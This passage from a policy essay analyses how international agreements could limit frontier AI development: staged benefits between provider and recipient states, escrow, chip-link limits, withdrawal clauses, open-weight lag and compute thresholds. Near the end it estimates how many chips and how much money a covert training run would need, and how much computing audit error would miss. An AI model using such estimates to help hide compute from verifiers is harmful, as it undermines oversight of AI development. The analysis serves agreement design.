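| Stage | Recipient: original schedule, with or without the lag | Recipient: early weights | Provider: original schedule | Provider: three-month lag | Provider: early weights |
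|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 26 |
| 2 | 9 | −15 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 10 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 21 | −3 | 10 | 58 | 38 |

*Each side's exposure at its worst moment in each stage, in the same illustrative units.*

Once it had the weights, the recipient could begin the halt at almost no risk. It could also quit after stage 1 with a net gain, before admitting any monitors. The provider's later exposure is probably too high in this table, since a copied model loses value as better ones appear. If the provider hands over a model at all, that is a reason to choose an older one, but an older model would reassure the recipient less.

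### What could protect the recipient?

A recipient would be safer with several providers, as long as they answered to different governments. Two American companies are not much better than one if the same department can stop both. If two providers under separate governments each have a 20% chance of defaulting in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 4%. A provider would object that it could no longer punish a violation by itself, much as the United States could not stop the Chinese and Russian fuel in 2008. The providers could agree to all suspend supplies if inspectors report a breach, but a mistaken report would then cut off everything at once.

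The provider could also put prepaid computing in escrow. It would buy a year's capacity at a data centre in a third country, and the operator would release it monthly as long as inspectors reported compliance. But the provider could not stop the supply if it learned of a breach from intelligence the inspectors did not have. The capacity would also lose value as newer chips appeared. The host country would have to be willing to refuse the provider, which Qatar was not willing to do in 2023.

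Chips on the recipient's own territory offer the strongest protection because they would keep working after a default, which is also why the provider would object to them most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that already had chips might be able to break out quickly, while one that had to rebuild the whole supply chain might need a decade or more.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a compromise that limits the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send out a model's answers but too slow for the constant updates that many groups would need to exchange to train a model together. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need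 physical access but not access to the recipient's code. However, researchers are getting better at training models across scattered sites, which would weaken this safeguard.

A notice period would give the recipient time to find another supplier or restart its own work. But if the provider had to give four months' notice and took three months to detect a breach, it would supply a cheat for seven months. The provider would want an exception for violations, and the recipient would worry that the provider might invent a violation. Quick fact-finding would help both sides. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. The provider could hold back new chips during that time but leave existing services running.

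*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) relies on mutual vulnerability instead of staged benefits. In its scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Scher and colleagues mention a related option, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. A state with such a switch could punish the other for breaking the deal even if it had no benefits to withhold. A leading provider would object to giving up its lead, and a false alarm could disable computers that hospitals depend on.

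### How the limits end

Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will eventually end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who expect a fixed limit to lapse can spend the remaining time preparing to expand. This is a form of the last-step problem. A state can stockpile chips and hire engineers without breaking the agreement, then race ahead on the day it expires.

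Past treaties are of limited help. Finke surveyed agreements on arms, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly covered what happens when one state wants to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke envisages raising the computing limit gradually, so that developers are not all freed from it at the same time.

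The vote after five years is a weak point. If an extension requires everyone's consent, a state that wants to resume development can simply refuse. Finke's proposal does not include payments, but a provider could offer a supply contract that continues only if the recipient votes for an extension.

A state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases this on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

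The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and to ship its large chip clusters abroad or disable them before its withdrawal took effect. A state that was leaving in order to build frontier AI would be unlikely to cooperate. If it refused, the draft would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

With either notice period, the limits would have to stay in force until the period ends, because the data centre in the earlier example, with 35,000 GB300 chips, could complete about seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations in four months.

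### Schedules for a moving frontier

Nuclear negotiators could take years over a schedule because the goods they bargained over kept their value. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1994, and a tonne of fuel oil gives as much heat. In an AI bargain, the benefits would become outdated within months, and so would the definition of a dangerous amount of computing.

The free substitutes for a provider's models are now months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of the best downloadable models by finding when a publicly available closed model first performed as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January at four months.

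A recipient that lost access could therefore fall back on a model about three months old. If the value of the best model doubles every year, the recipient would lose about 16% of that value, which is a weak punishment. The provider has more leverage in some fields. In cybersecurity, the gap is six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, so the loss would be about 30%.

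The three-month figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Providers would probably do better to withhold computing power than access to a model, because the recipient would still need chips to run an open model. The gap would also widen if China joined the providers and stopped its companies from publishing weights.

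Any delay does more harm when AI progress is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal company data that outside evaluators rarely see, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

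If the estimate of a twofold speedup is right, a state that cheats undetected for three months gains as much as it would have in six months at the old pace. This supports the provider's case for restraint first. But a recipient that stops would also fall behind twice as fast, which supports its case for early benefits. Losing access would also hurt the recipient more. If the value of the best model doubled every six months, a recipient three months behind would lose 29% of that value, compared with 16% if it doubled every year. Both sides therefore have reason to prefer stages shorter than six months.

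Shorter stages are useful only if inspectors can keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review almost four months later, on 5 November, even though Anthropic had cooperated and shared extensive private data. Inspectors in a reluctant state would probably be slower.

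Outsiders also overestimated how much computing a frontier model needs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June the company has recommended that regulation apply from 10²⁵ operations instead.

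A smaller training run is easier to hide because it needs fewer chips. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, a secret project would need about 13,000 of them to complete 10²⁶ operations in three months, which would cost roughly $400 million at 2025 prices. To complete 10²⁵ operations in the same time, it would need only about 1,300, which would cost roughly $40 million.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing. One reply concluded that covert projects would be easier and a pause therefore shorter. Another noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest may have used more, and that the danger depends on how much computing the most harmful abilities require. The disclosure does less damage to Scher and colleagues' plan than to one with a limit of 10²⁶,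 because their limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower.

Negotiators could also limit what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. Such a limit would tighten automatically as methods improved. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, so a recipient could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

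Audits of how a data centre uses its chips would leave a gap as well. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that with extra safeguards auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead them. If auditors missed 6% of the 35,000-chip data centre's work for three months, the recipient could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations undetected. That is three times the threshold Anthropic recommends and more than thirty times Scher and colleagues' limit. For a recipient with that many chips, stage 3 would have to include fewer chips or slower connections between them, since an audit alone could miss a frontier training run.
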